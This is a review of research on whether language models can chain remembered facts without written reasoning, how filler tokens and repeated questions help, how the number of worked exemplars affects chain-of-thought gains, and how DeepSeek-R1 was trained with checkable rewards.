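In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) traced where in the network each lookup happens. They used a method called Patchscopes, which copies the network's internal state at one word into a different prompt designed to elicit a description of it. If the model then describes John Lennon, the copied state must have contained information about him.

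When the models answered correctly, the bridge entity (such as Lennon) usually appeared in early layers, at the last word of "the performer of Imagine". The answer appeared in later layers, at the end of the question. In Llama 2 13B, which has 40 layers, the bridge entity first appeared at around layer 8 on average and the answer at around layer 17. When the models failed despite knowing both facts, the researchers could still find the bridge entity in 41 to 78 percent of cases, so the first lookup had worked in many of these failures.

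A model runs through its layers only once per token. If it stores the fact about Lennon's spouse mainly in early layers and identifies Lennon too late, it has already passed the layers where it could retrieve that fact. Once the model writes "John Lennon", the name enters again at the first layer, just as a written intermediate result does in arithmetic.

To test this explanation, Biran and colleagues copied the internal state from a later layer into an earlier one and let the model continue, which gave it another chance to use the early layers. This technique, called back-patching, produced the right answer in 32 to 66 percent of the failed cases, depending on the model and on where in the question they applied it. That measure is generous, because they counted a success if any pair of layers worked, and a network with 32 layers has 496 possible pairs. They acknowledge that back-patching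 isn't a practical way to answer questions, since nobody knows in advance which pair to use.

An earlier study, *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024), also found that the second hop was weaker. It used prompts about people such as the mother of the singer of "Superstition". It found strong evidence that models identify the singer internally, but only moderate evidence that they then use stored information about him. Larger models were better at the first hop but not at the second.

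The order of the layers can't explain everything, though. Balesni and colleagues point out that if facts were spread evenly through the network, about half of the pairs would be in the right order by luck, and accuracy should be around 50 percent. But their models did no better than random guessing. They also forced the right order in Llama 3 8B by training the first fact of each pair into lower layers and the second into higher ones, but this didn't help. Rewarding the network during training for representing the bridge entity internally didn't help either.

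Their own hypothesis is that the internal pattern that makes the model output the bridge entity may differ from the pattern it needs as a cue for the next fact. In training, the model learns to output "Hay" when it reads about Russ's spouse, and separately to output "Showing" when it reads about Hay. Writing out the steps turns "Hay" into ordinary input for the second step. For real facts, the mismatch can't be complete, because in the back-patching experiment early layers could often use a state from a later one.

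Training on more combined questions can teach latent reasoning, but when Yao and colleagues trained small models from scratch on chains of relations, the amount of data needed grew exponentially with the number of hops. Ordinary pretraining also produces a little of this ability. Yang, Kassner and colleagues followed OLMo 7B, a model with public training data, and examined 110 combined questions for which it learned both facts. It answered 13 of them correctly at some point, and in 12 of those cases it had learned the separate facts first. It had never seen the starting point and the answer together in a training sequence.

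### Longer chains of real facts

By early 2026, the best models could do far more. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (Greenblatt, January 2026) reports results on new questions built from real facts. One two-hop question is which element's atomic number equals the age at which Nikola Tesla died. He died at 86, so the answer is radon. Three-hop questions add another lookup. For instance, a number may identify a prizewinner, whose year of birth is the answer.

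The questions link facts that are rarely related, so the models are unlikely to have memorised the combinations. Always giving the most common answer would score under 5 percent. The prompts told the models to answer immediately, and some also included filler tokens (the numbers from 1 to 300) between the question and the answer.

| Model | Two-hop accuracy (%) | Three-hop accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
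| GPT-4, best setting | 9.7 | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4, no filler | 17 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4, with filler | 31 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, no filler | 46 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with filler | 60 | 34 |

Every model scored at or near chance on four-hop questions when it couldn't reason in writing. Claude Opus 4.5, at least, knew nearly all the necessary facts, since it answered 99.7 percent of the individual hops correctly when they were asked separately. With written reasoning, it got 96.8 percent of the whole test right. Without it, Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4, and writing raised its score on two-hop questions by more than 60 points.

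The choice of facts also affects the result. Opus 4's score rose from 31 to 52 percent on a set of two-hop questions that Greenblatt expected to use more familiar facts, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60 to 53 percent.

Gemini's scores are less certain than the other models' because Google did not let users switch off its reasoning. Greenblatt worked around this by starting the model's reply for it, putting 20 exemplars in the prompt and marking an answer wrong if any reasoning came back with it. The service could still have run reasoning without returning it, which could have raised the scores. Greenblatt estimated a little under a 10 percent chance that this had significantly inflated the results. Gemini's near-chance score on four-hop questions supports that judgement, since even a little hidden reasoning should have solved many of them. The method may also have understated Gemini's ability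 by putting the model in an unfamiliar situation.

### Adding facts is easier than chaining them

A separate experiment asked models to add two numbers they had to recall, such as an element's atomic number and a person's age at death. Neither number depends on the other, so a model can look up both at once and then add them. Opus 4.5 answered 85.7 percent of these questions correctly without written steps when the prompt contained ten examples and repeated the question five times. Gemini 3 Pro got 89.0 percent with filler tokens.

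In the harder version, the model must name the element whose atomic number equals the sum. This adds only one easy lookup, but the model can't do it until it has the sum. Opus 4.5's accuracy fell to 7.3 percent and Gemini's to 36.0 percent. The harder version also leaves out atomic numbers as starting facts, but that can hardly account for Opus 4.5's drop of 78 points. Adding a sequential step evidently reduced Opus 4.5's accuracy much more than adding a second fact did.

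The experiment came from a prediction by another researcher, Leo Gao, who doubted in January 2023 that language models would soon learn to combine facts without chain of thought. One of Gao's test questions is to add the atomic number of uranium to Euler's age at death (92 + 76 = 168). Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each answered correctly in all 128 attempts. The other is to name the element whose atomic number equals Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube (76 + 6 = 82, lead). Gemini was right 80 percent of the time with filler tokens and 20 percent without. Opus 4.5 never got it right in 128 attempts.

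### Why meaningless text can help

Filler tokens did not help older models. In 2022, Wei and colleagues found no gain when LaMDA wrote dots before its answer. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reported that filler made no difference to Claude 2 or GPT-3.5 on common tests, but warned that this might not hold for larger models.

That caution was justified. In a companion post from December 2025, *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt tested models on 907 fairly easy competition problems in mathematics. The models had to give the answer immediately, after reading either the problem alone, the problem followed by the numbers 1 to 300, or the problem five times. These are some of the accuracies, in percent:

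| Model | Problem once | With filler | Problem five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 16.6 | 16.9 | 16.5 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 12.1 | 12.9 | 13.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.0 | 29.1 | 31.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 37.0 | 44.0 | 42.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2 | 51.0 | 51.2 |

Repetition had a larger effect on pure calculation. On generated expressions with five to seven operations, showing the problem ten times raised Opus 4.5's score from 46.2 to 60.4 percent. Counting to 1,000 helped it less than counting to 100. The largest effect was on the sums of two facts. With no exemplars in the prompt, repeating the question five times raised Opus 4.5's score from 64.7 to 84.7 percent, nearly its score with both exemplars and repeats.

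The benefit of filler seems to come from the extra tokens themselves, not from the prompt's promise of extra space to think. When Greenblatt told Opus 4.5 that filler would follow but included none, the model scored 45.8 percent on the competition problems, almost the same as without the promise. Repeated dots and "lorem ipsum" placeholder text worked about as well as numbers.

Filler tokens give the network more positions at which to compute in parallel, but no more layers. This fits their strong effect on sums of facts, where the network can split the lookups across positions. It is less clear why filler tokens also help with chained lookups. With more positions, the network may more often finish the first lookup early enough to begin the second.

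Repeating a question may also help because the model processes each word using only the text up to that point. When it first reads "What element has atomic number", it can't use the mention of Tesla's age that comes later. When it reads the same words in the second copy, it can use the whole question.

Not every recent model benefits from filler. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested 13 models on arithmetic and four-digit multiplication, with the numbers 1 to 100 as filler. Gemini 3 and the Claude Opus models improved most, while GLM-5 showed no significant gain on either task. GPT-5.5 already got 98.5 percent of the multiplications right without filler and 100 percent with it.

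Filler and repeats close only a small part of the gap between direct answers and written reasoning. With written reasoning, Opus 4.5 solved 90.6 percent of the competition problems, about 40 points more than with filler.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra extended the limit again in September 2026. Rohan Subramani (2026) wrote 24 new questions and compared Astra with an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, instructing both to answer with their first token. Each model made 540 attempts, and the service reported no hidden reasoning in any of them.

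Four of the questions form a natural experiment, because each adds a step to the start of the previous one. The shortest asks the model to find the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in the surname, and name the element with that atomic number. The second describes Belgrade, instead of naming it, as the national capital farthest down the Danube. The third also describes the Danube as the longest river through Ulm, and the fourth describes Ulm as Einstein's birthplace.

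| Starting point | Steps to the answer | Astra (%) | Sol (%) | Attempts per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 3 | 100 | 30 | 20 |
| The Danube | 4 | 70 | 0 | 50 |
| Ulm | 5 | 62 | 4 | 50 |
| Einstein | 6 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

Adding Einstein's birthplace, a well-known fact, to the chain cut Astra's accuracy from 62 to 20 percent, so chain length seems to limit the model even when the added fact is easy. Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, and Sol's at two or three, but describes the study as unsystematic. It has few questions, and Astra may have reached some answers without going through every step.

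*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) compares Astra with GPT-5.5 on a much larger set of tests, again without written reasoning. Astra's accuracy on competition mathematics was 77 percent, compared with 39 for GPT-5.5, and filler added up to 12 points more. On GSM1k, word problems modelled on GSM8K, Astra scored 97 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 84. Chain of thought can therefore add at most 3 points for Astra on such problems, compared with about 50 for 2024 models. Astra also solved an "n-hop lookup" test perfectly, with up to ten hops, but failed on much shorter chains of remembered facts, so the two tests probably measure different skills.

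The same post estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. It puts Astra's time horizon without written reasoning at roughly 15 to 40 minutes, compared with 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. The estimate for Astra depends heavily on the assumption that the model would fail ten imaginary, much longer tasks, which the researchers added because it had solved so many of the real ones.

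Nobody outside OpenAI knows for certain why Astra improved so much. Press reports describe it as a looped transformer, a network that runs some of its layers more than once to produce each token. Sebastian Raschka (2026) warns that the reports may have misunderstood the design, and notes that a larger network would also do more computation per token. Subramani thinks looping could give a model several chances to retrieve facts stored in its early layers. This is plausible, since back-patching did something similar by hand. OpenAI instead attributes the improvement to Astra's greater intelligence, but Subramani finds that explanation unsatisfying.

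### Why the gain on StrategyQA is so much smaller

Chain of thought raised text-davinci-002's score by 25 points on Bamboogle but lowered it by half a point on StrategyQA. Both tests require a model to recall facts and combine them, so that requirement can't explain the difference.

One likely cause is whether one lookup depends on another. A model can look up the two dates in the Aristotle question in parallel, like the two facts in a sum. In a question about the performer's spouse, the second lookup needs the result of the first. Opus 4.5 answered most sums directly and almost none of the questions that added a dependent lookup. Only some StrategyQA questions contain a dependent lookup.

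Lucky guesses on yes/no questions also raise StrategyQA scores when models answer directly. Yang, Kassner and colleagues left comparison questions out of their SOCRATES dataset because such guesses are hard to rule out. They also removed questions that models could likely answer through shortcuts. StrategyQA still has questions like whether Aristotle used a laptop, which a model may be able to answer from a vague association between Aristotle and antiquity.

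Another difference is that composability counts only questions for which the model knows both facts. Let k be the share of such questions in a test, and suppose that a model fails all the others. Then

CoT gain ≈ k × (composability with written steps − latent composability)

For GPT-4o on SOCRATES, the part in brackets is 92.8 − 7.6 = 85.2 points. A model with the same abilities that knew both facts for only half of the questions would gain about 43 points. The formula ignores lucky guesses, so it fits StrategyQA only loosely, but it implies that a gain can be small for two reasons. Weak models often lack the facts, which makes k small, and strong models already answer most StrategyQA questions directly, which makes the part in brackets small.

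Chain of thought made no overall difference on MuSiQue, but the prompts there probably included the facts. Models are much better at combining facts that are in the prompt. When Greenblatt gave Opus 4.5 tables of all the facts and repeated the question, it answered two-hop and three-hop questions perfectly without writing out any steps.

The results on the Chinese benchmark by You and colleagues are harder to explain. The questions require models to recall and chain facts, often with a year as the link, yet GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 56 to 60 percent with direct prompts. On SOCRATES, GPT-4o scored 5.7 percent when the bridge was a year. Shortcuts might account for part of the difference. The models on the Chinese benchmark might also have written out steps without being asked, which Yang, Kassner and colleagues used a special instruction to prevent on SOCRATES. If they did, the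 small gains from chain-of-thought prompting on the Chinese benchmark come from comparing one chain of thought with another.

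## Does the number of worked examples in the prompt matter?

Worked examples can change a model's score by many points, but they have seldom changed which kinds of question benefit from chain of thought. Recent chat models write out steps without any examples, and they often do at least as well without them on grade-school arithmetic. Examples help more when the model is weak or the task follows an unfamiliar rule. Nearly all the experiments use mathematics, so we can learn little from them about how many examples work best for questions like those in StrategyQA.

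### What an exemplar can do

A worked example can show the answer format, for instance by ending with "The answer is 9". It can also show that the user wants written steps. It can even give the model a way of solving the problem that it would not otherwise have used.

Researchers can partly separate the effects of format, steps and procedure by changing the prompt. A few-shot direct prompt shows the format but no steps, while "Let's think step by step" elicits steps without showing a format or a procedure. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-3 exemplars with invalid reasoning, which showed a format and steps but a faulty procedure. These exemplars still preserved about three quarters of the gain from chain-of-thought prompting.

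Exemplars can affect both scores that make up the CoT gain. If they raise both equally, the gain stays the same. Something close to this happened with GPT-3 on StrategyQA. The table combines the zero-shot results that Kojima and colleagues got with their plainer answer phrase and the few-shot results of Wei and colleagues for the same version of the model. Each cell gives accuracy in percent, first with direct answering and then with chain of thought.

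| Test | No exemplars | With exemplars |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 12.5 → 40.5 | 15.6 → 46.9 |
| StrategyQA | 54.3 → 52.3 | 65.9 → 65.4 |

On StrategyQA, both methods scored 12 to 13 points higher with exemplars, and the gain from chain-of-thought prompting stayed close to zero. On GSM8K, the gain was 28 points without exemplars and 31 with them. The two papers worded their prompts differently, so exemplars may not account for the whole change in scores.

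Most studies of exemplar numbers test only chain-of-thought prompts. They show how accuracy changes as exemplars are added, but not how the gain changes.

### From none to a handful

Wei and colleagues varied the number of examples in 2022 and found that chain of thought kept its advantage over direct answering. Sprague and colleagues compared zero-shot and few-shot prompts on 12 of their tests, using from one example (on MuSR) to eight (on GSM8K). Adding examples changed the size of some gains from chain of thought, mainly on symbolic tests, but made little difference to which tests gained. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B gained 66.9 points without examples and 66.3 with them.

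The one exception was MuSR's problems about assigning people to tasks. Ten of the 14 models had done worse on these with chain of thought when the prompt had no exemplar, but chain of thought began to help when the prompt had one. Sprague and colleagues think this is because the last step, turning the reasoning into an answer, is complicated to describe in instructions and clearer in an example. If so, the exemplar taught the models how to do that step.

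Each test used only one few-shot prompt, so we can't tell from this comparison whether two examples would work as well as eight. The number can matter in other kinds of task. On the pattern problems that Zheng and colleagues tested, for example, chain of thought fell further behind direct answering as they added examples.

### Right answers that a program marked wrong

In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) found that some of the apparent benefit of exemplars on GSM8K came from a scoring error in widely available evaluation software. They tested recent open models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Ministral families on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of 5,000 harder competition problems. With or without exemplars, they instructed the model to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box using a standard typesetting command, so they were comparing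 few-shot with zero-shot chain of thought.

The software took the last number in the output as the answer, so it recorded the wrong answer when a model boxed the right one and then wrote another number. In a problem about how fast Marissa must walk the rest of a trail, the model boxed the correct answer, 6, but the software recorded 12. Such errors were less common with exemplars, because each exemplar ended with its boxed answer and the models copied that ending. Few-shot prompts therefore scored higher than zero-shot prompts, even though the zero-shot reasoning was no worse.

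When the researchers changed the scoring program to read the boxed number, the zero-shot prompt beat every few-shot prompt in their first comparison. That comparison was uneven because they corrected only the zero-shot scores. In later experiments they applied the corrected rule to all prompts, and eight exemplars still did about as well as none, or worse, for most models.

The researchers chose the eight exemplars in several ways, such as picking problems at random or taking those with the most steps. They also varied the number of exemplars from two to eight for Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 72 billion parameters. On GSM8K, the few prompts that beat zero-shot did so by only about 0.2 percentage points, or roughly three problems out of 1,319. On MATH, almost every few-shot prompt did worse than zero-shot.

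To find out which part of an exemplar had raised the uncorrected scores, Cheng and colleagues replaced more and more of it with "xxx":

- the question only;
- the question and the working, leaving the phrase "So the answer is" and the answer;
- everything, including that phrase.

Accuracy fell at each stage and returned to the uncorrected zero-shot level when everything was masked. Leaving only the final phrase unmasked still helped. Because this experiment used the faulty scoring rule, it mainly measured how well the exemplars led models to end with their answer. The results are good evidence that exemplars improved the format, but they can't show how much exemplars improved the reasoning.

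Another experiment tested whether the content of the worked solutions mattered by replacing half the words, shuffling all of them, or replacing every word. These changes usually did little harm to the performance of Qwen2.5 models, and the 72-billion-parameter version sometimes did slightly better with half the words replaced. The researchers also found that Qwen2.5 7B put low attention weight on the worked examples when it produced its answer. They concluded that strong models tend to ignore the examples.

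Models don't completely ignore the exemplars, because their scores depend on where the exemplars came from. Exemplars written by two more capable models, Qwen2.5-Max and DeepSeek-R1, generally led to better scores than ordinary ones. On MATH, six exemplars from Qwen2.5-Max even raised Qwen2.5 72B's score above its zero-shot level.

Llama 3.1 8B's errors on GSM8K support the same conclusion. The model got 92 problems wrong only when it had no exemplars and 91 wrong only when it had eight. Adding exemplars therefore changed the outcome on 183 problems but the overall score by only one. Exemplars evidently affected how the model worked through the problems, but they helped about as often as they hurt.

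With corrected scoring, exemplars did significantly improve the accuracy of three weaker models, the older Llama 2 7B and Qwen 7B and the very small Llama 3.2 1B. The slightly larger Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 1.5B did best without exemplars. Cheng and colleagues suggest that recent models were trained on so many worked solutions that a few more in the prompt add nothing new. That would explain why exemplars looked more useful in 2022 than they do now.

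### Eight exemplars that lowered the score

Worked exemplars clearly reduced arithmetic accuracy in a side test in *TEMPER* (Dokme, Reichman and Heck, 2026), a study of how emotional wording affects reasoning. The researchers gave 12 open models 400 GSM8K problems in their original wording. Average accuracy was 80.9 percent with an instruction to solve the problem step by step and 74.9 percent with eight exemplars, and all 12 models did worse with exemplars. The smallest, Llama 3.2 1B, fell from 34.0 to 19.5 percent, while Llama 3.3 70B fell only from 97.5 to 96.2 percent. On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, four exemplars barely changed the average, from 85.5 to 85.0 percent.

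Dokme and colleagues think the simple exemplars probably constrained how the models reasoned. But their few-shot prompt also left out the instruction to solve the problem step by step, so the exemplars weren't the only change. Cheng and colleagues repeated the instruction in each exemplar, and Llama 3.2 1B did better with exemplars than without. Results for Llama 3.1 8B also conflict. Exemplars lowered its GSM8K score by 5.8 points in the *TEMPER* experiment, but Sprague and colleagues report a score one point higher with exemplars than without. For these models, the wording around the exemplars may matter more than whether the prompt includes them.

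The same study shows that recent models write out steps with little prompting. A third prompt asked only for an answer, with the final number after a marker. Llama 3.1 8B scored 84.0 percent with this prompt, compared with 18.5 percent when Sprague and colleagues told it to answer immediately. It must have written out its working in most cases without an instruction or an exemplar. For such a model, an exemplar that only shows that steps are wanted adds nothing.

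### When the rule is unfamiliar

GSM8K is a poor test of whether exemplars can teach a procedure, because recent models have already practised that kind of arithmetic. In *Iterative In-Context Learning to Enhance LLMs Abstract Reasoning*, Fioravanti, Zavatteri and colleagues (2026) reversed a rule that models know well by putting addition before multiplication, so that 3 + 2 × 4 is 20, not 11. Every prompt stated the new rule and asked for step-by-step reasoning, and the exemplars showed how to apply the rule.

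The researchers compared random exemplars with ones chosen for each model. They gave the model practice problems one at a time and turned the ones it got wrong into exemplars with correct working. The most successful exemplars usually came from simple expressions with one level of brackets, even when the test expressions were harder. The table gives percent accuracy on sets of 200 expressions.

| Model | Levels of brackets in test | No exemplars | 10 random | 10 simple, chosen from errors |
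|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1 | 63.5 | 90.5 | 96.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2 | 13.3 | 17.0 | 19.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1 | 94.7 | 97.5 | 97.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2 | 46.5 | 67.5 | 76.5 |
| DeepSeek reasoning model | 1 | 95.5 | 80.5 | 96.0 |
| DeepSeek reasoning model | 2 | 36.0 | 48.5 | 61.0 |

(The rows for two levels use the hardest of the three sets with that depth.)

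Ten random exemplars raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's score by 27 points on the simplest expressions. Since the prompt already stated the rule and asked for steps, the exemplars probably helped the model apply the rule consistently. But the DeepSeek reasoning model did 15 points worse with random exemplars on simple expressions, although the researchers ran it only once in each condition because of the cost. On expressions with three levels of brackets, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored about 14 percent with or without random exemplars.

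When the researchers varied the number of worked examples from 0 to 50, accuracy levelled off at about ten. They describe the same pattern for all their datasets, prompts and ways of choosing examples. The table suggests that the choice of examples can matter as much as including them. For Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking on problems with two levels of brackets, the first ten random examples added 21 points, and replacing them with better ones added another 9.

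### One exemplar or five?

One worked example was enough in a small experiment by Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough*. They tested four Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained to write long chains of thought before answering, using AIME24, a set of 30 difficult competition problems. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Exemplars | 1.5B | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
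| 0 | 3.3 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 13.3 | 23.3 | 36.7 | 56.7 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 10.0 | 26.7 | 40.0 |
| 3 | 10.0 | 20.0 | 23.3 | 30.0 |
| 4 | 6.7 | 23.3 | 33.3 | 43.3 |
| 5 | 6.7 | 20.0 | 33.0 | 43.3 |

Ge and colleagues claim that one exemplar was best across all datasets and models, but they varied the number only on AIME24. One exemplar gave every model its best score on that benchmark, tied with four exemplars for the 7B model. Each problem is worth 3.3 points, so the smallest model solved four problems at best and one at worst. Scores rise and fall irregularly between two and five exemplars, which suggests that the choice of exemplars had a large effect.

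The scores without exemplars are suspiciously low for models trained to solve mathematical problems. When the prompt contained only the question, the 32B model wrote self-corrections such as "Wait" about 414 times per problem. Five exemplars reduced this to fewer than three, so they may have helped by stopping the model from repeatedly correcting itself. That can't be the whole explanation, because "Let's think step by step" reduced the number to about eight and accuracy still reached only 13.3 percent.

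On GSM8K, five worked examples had no consistent advantage over the simple instruction. The 7B model scored higher with the examples (81.1 percent compared with 69.6), but the 32B model scored lower (83.2 percent compared with 92.0). The 1.5B model scored only 5.7 percent when given the question alone, and the researchers limited outputs to 2,048 tokens, so cut-off or unreadable answers may have distorted some of these comparisons.

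### Up to 128 exemplars

Recent models can read prompts that contain hundreds of exemplars. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested up to 128 exemplars with written working. ("ICL" stands for in-context learning, or learning from the prompt.) They compared reasoning tests with classification tests, such as identifying what a bank customer is asking about, where the exemplars had no working. They also compared ordinary chat models with reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering.

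Accuracy on classification improved steadily with more exemplars. On mathematics and other reasoning tests, the accuracy of ordinary models became unstable and often fell. Even a model as large as Llama 3.3 70B lost accuracy in some cases. Reasoning models improved in mathematics with more exemplars, though not always steadily. The table gives accuracy in percent for two of them. Geometry and number theory are parts of the MATH test, and DetectiveQA asks questions about detective novels.

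| Model | Test | 16 exemplars | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Geometry | 66.2 | 65.8 | 65.1 | 73.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | Number theory | 86.7 | 88.0 | 86.3 | 90.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | DetectiveQA | 76.0 | 74.0 | 70.8 | 72.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | Geometry | 76.0 | 74.7 | 75.4 | 75.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | Number theory | 89.6 | 91.1 | 88.6 | 91.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | DetectiveQA | 80.5 | 82.5 | 83.8 | 85.7 |

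Qwen3-14B gained 7 points on geometry between 16 and 128 exemplars, but all of the improvement came after 64. GPT-5.2 didn't improve on geometry at all. Results from a single order of exemplars can be misleading, so Chung and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with new exemplars in five random orders. The next table gives the average accuracy and standard deviation across the five orders. The last column is for 90 exemplars on geometry and 128 on number theory.

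| Model | Test | 16 exemplars | 32 | 64 | 90 or 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Geometry | 23.6 ± 3.6 | 22.2 ± 8.1 | 26.0 ± 6.4 | 32.8 ± 6.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Geometry | 58.4 ± 0.8 | 59.0 ± 0.9 | 57.7 ± 1.1 | 57.4 ± 1.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Number theory | 83.5 ± 0.8 | 85.2 ± 0.5 | 88.0 ± 0.8 | 86.9 ± 1.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | Number theory | 86.3 ± 0.9 | 88.1 ± 0.3 | 88.9 ± 0.8 | 91.2 ± 0.8 |

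The averages for Qwen3-14B rose at every stage, which is better evidence of a benefit than the jump on geometry. Qwen2.5-14B, an ordinary model, gained nothing from examples beyond the first 16.

In their main experiment, Chung and colleagues found that order mattered more as they added exemplars to reasoning prompts, the opposite of what happens in classification. The repeat only partly supports this, since the standard deviation grew steadily for Qwen2.5-14B but not for Qwen3-14B. For Llama 3.1 8B, it was largest at 32 exemplars, at more than a third of the average score.

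The order of the examples could also matter more than their number. When the researchers arranged 16 geometry examples so that each led gradually to the next, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 76.0 to 81.2 percent. Increasing the number of examples from 16 to 128 in the original order left accuracy almost unchanged.

### Do 128 exemplars teach a procedure?

Chung and colleagues argue that reasoning models learn procedures from the prompt when it contains enough worked examples. To test this, they kept every example's question and answer but replaced the working with that of the first example. The table gives accuracy on geometry, in percent.

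| Model | Working in the exemplars | 16 exemplars | 128 exemplars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Correct | 57.6 | 67.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Same for all | 57.6 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | Correct | 66.2 | 73.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | Same for all | 67.0 | 70.6 |

With 128 exemplars, correct working added 1.3 points for Qwen3-8B and 2.5 for Qwen3-14B. The researchers take this as direct evidence that the models learn procedures. But most of the benefit of extra exemplars did not depend on correct working. Between 16 and 128 exemplars, Qwen3-8B gained 9.4 points with correct working and still gained 8.1 when almost every exemplar had the same irrelevant working. Qwen3-14B gained about half as much with the irrelevant working as with correct working.

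The questions and answers in the examples may have helped, or the added prompt length may have. When Opus 4.5 added two recalled facts, repeating the question made examples almost unnecessary, and a longer prompt may have helped here in the same way.

Ordinary models benefited even from exemplars with wrong answers. Chung and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B solve training problems in geometry, then used only its solutions with incorrect final answers as exemplars. The model averaged 35.6 percent with 16 of these, compared with 23.6 percent with 16 correct solutions from the dataset. Its scores also varied much less with the order of the exemplars. The researchers suggest that a model can make better use of solutions it easily understands, and that its own are the easiest. Another possibility is that the dataset's solutions led the model to imitate a style in which it reasons badly. Under either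 explanation, a lack of correct procedures in the prompt was not limiting the model's performance.

Choosing examples that resemble the test question didn't help with reasoning either. It improved accuracy on the banking questions, where similar questions usually have the same label. On geometry, number theory and DetectiveQA, it gave lower accuracy than choosing the least similar examples. Two geometry problems can look alike but need different methods. One test problem was about a right triangle with a line drawn from its right angle to the opposite side. The most similar example also involved right triangles, but its solution relied on their 60-degree angles, which didn't help with the test problem.

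### What is known about multi-hop questions

Very little of this evidence concerns implicit multi-hop questions. The comparison by Sprague and colleagues includes StrategyQA, but only with zero and six exemplars. It suggests that even with six exemplars, chain-of-thought prompting helps less on StrategyQA than on arithmetic. It can't show whether the small gain on StrategyQA would change with one, twenty or a hundred exemplars.

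The questions in the Chinese benchmark by You and colleagues state the steps. Adding one worked example to the prompt raised average accuracy with chain of thought by 0.5 points and lowered it with direct answering by 1.4. The average gain from chain of thought therefore grew from 1.0 to 2.9 points, mostly because the direct scores fell, though differences this small could be due to chance.

DetectiveQA's questions may be closer to implicit multi-hop questions, since the solver has to work out which clues in a story matter. However, the story supplies the facts, which a StrategyQA question does not. Between 16 and 128 exemplars, GPT-5.2 improved by 5 points and Qwen3-14B lost 3. The percentages imply that the test had 154 questions, so GPT-5.2 got eight more right and Qwen3-14B got five fewer.

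An experiment with very small models shows how an exemplar could help with a multi-hop question. In *Are Transformers Able to Reason by Connecting Separated Knowledge in Training Data?*, Yin and Wang (2025) represented facts as letters with numerical values. If B is always one more than A, for example, a model can calculate B from A. They trained three-layer transformers on short pieces of longer chains, mixed with irrelevant letters, and then prompted them for a complete chain that had never appeared in training.

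Without a worked example, the models could work out the next value from correct earlier steps, but they almost never produced the right letters in the right order. With one worked example of the complete chain, accuracy rose sharply. More examples added little and sometimes reduced it.

The exemplar used the same chain of letters as the test question, with different numbers, so it gave the model the entire plan. Exemplars for StrategyQA can't do this, because most questions need a plan of their own. An exemplar that compares the densities of a pear and water shows that looking up properties can be useful, but it doesn't show the model that it should compare dates to decide whether Aristotle used a laptop. Adding more exemplars would help with planning only if some of them needed the same kind of plan as the test question.

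## What changes when a model has been trained to reason before it answers?

A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought whether or not the prompt asks for one, so researchers compare its scores with reasoning switched on and off instead of comparing two prompts. On GSM8K, reasoning can add almost nothing, because recent models solve up to about 95 percent of the problems with it off, usually by writing a short solution. Accuracy on questions that chain several facts often rises by 10 points or more, and reasoning even helps models recall single facts. Researchers have rarely tested reasoning models in both modes on implicit multi-hop questions like those in StrategyQA, so it is unclear how much of the original difference in benefit between arithmetic and these questions remains.

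### Training on answers that a program can check

The Chinese company DeepSeek describes one way to train such a model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its researchers took a model that had learned to predict text and gave it problems in mathematics, programming and logic whose answers a program can check, but no worked solutions. A standing instruction told the model to write its reasoning first and its answer second, and left the length and method open. The training, a form of reinforcement learning, repeats these steps:

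1. The model writes 16 solutions to a problem.
2. A program gives each solution a reward for a correct final answer, and another for following the format.
3. The training algorithm compares each reward with the rewards of the whole group.
4. It adjusts the weights to make the better solutions more likely and the worse ones less likely.

The comparison in step 3 uses the formula

A_i = (r_i − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

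where r_i is the reward for solution i. Suppose that 4 of the 16 answers are correct, and ignore the reward for format. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct solution gets +1.7 and each wrong one −0.6. If all 16 are correct, or all wrong, the rewards don't differ and the model learns nothing from the problem.

During DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training, a program checked the model's final answers but not its reasoning, so training favoured whatever working led to more correct answers. This turned out to be long working. The model wrote longer solutions as training went on, and it began to check its results and try other approaches. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition problems rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. That increase is not a CoT gain, because training changed the model as well as the length of its solutions.

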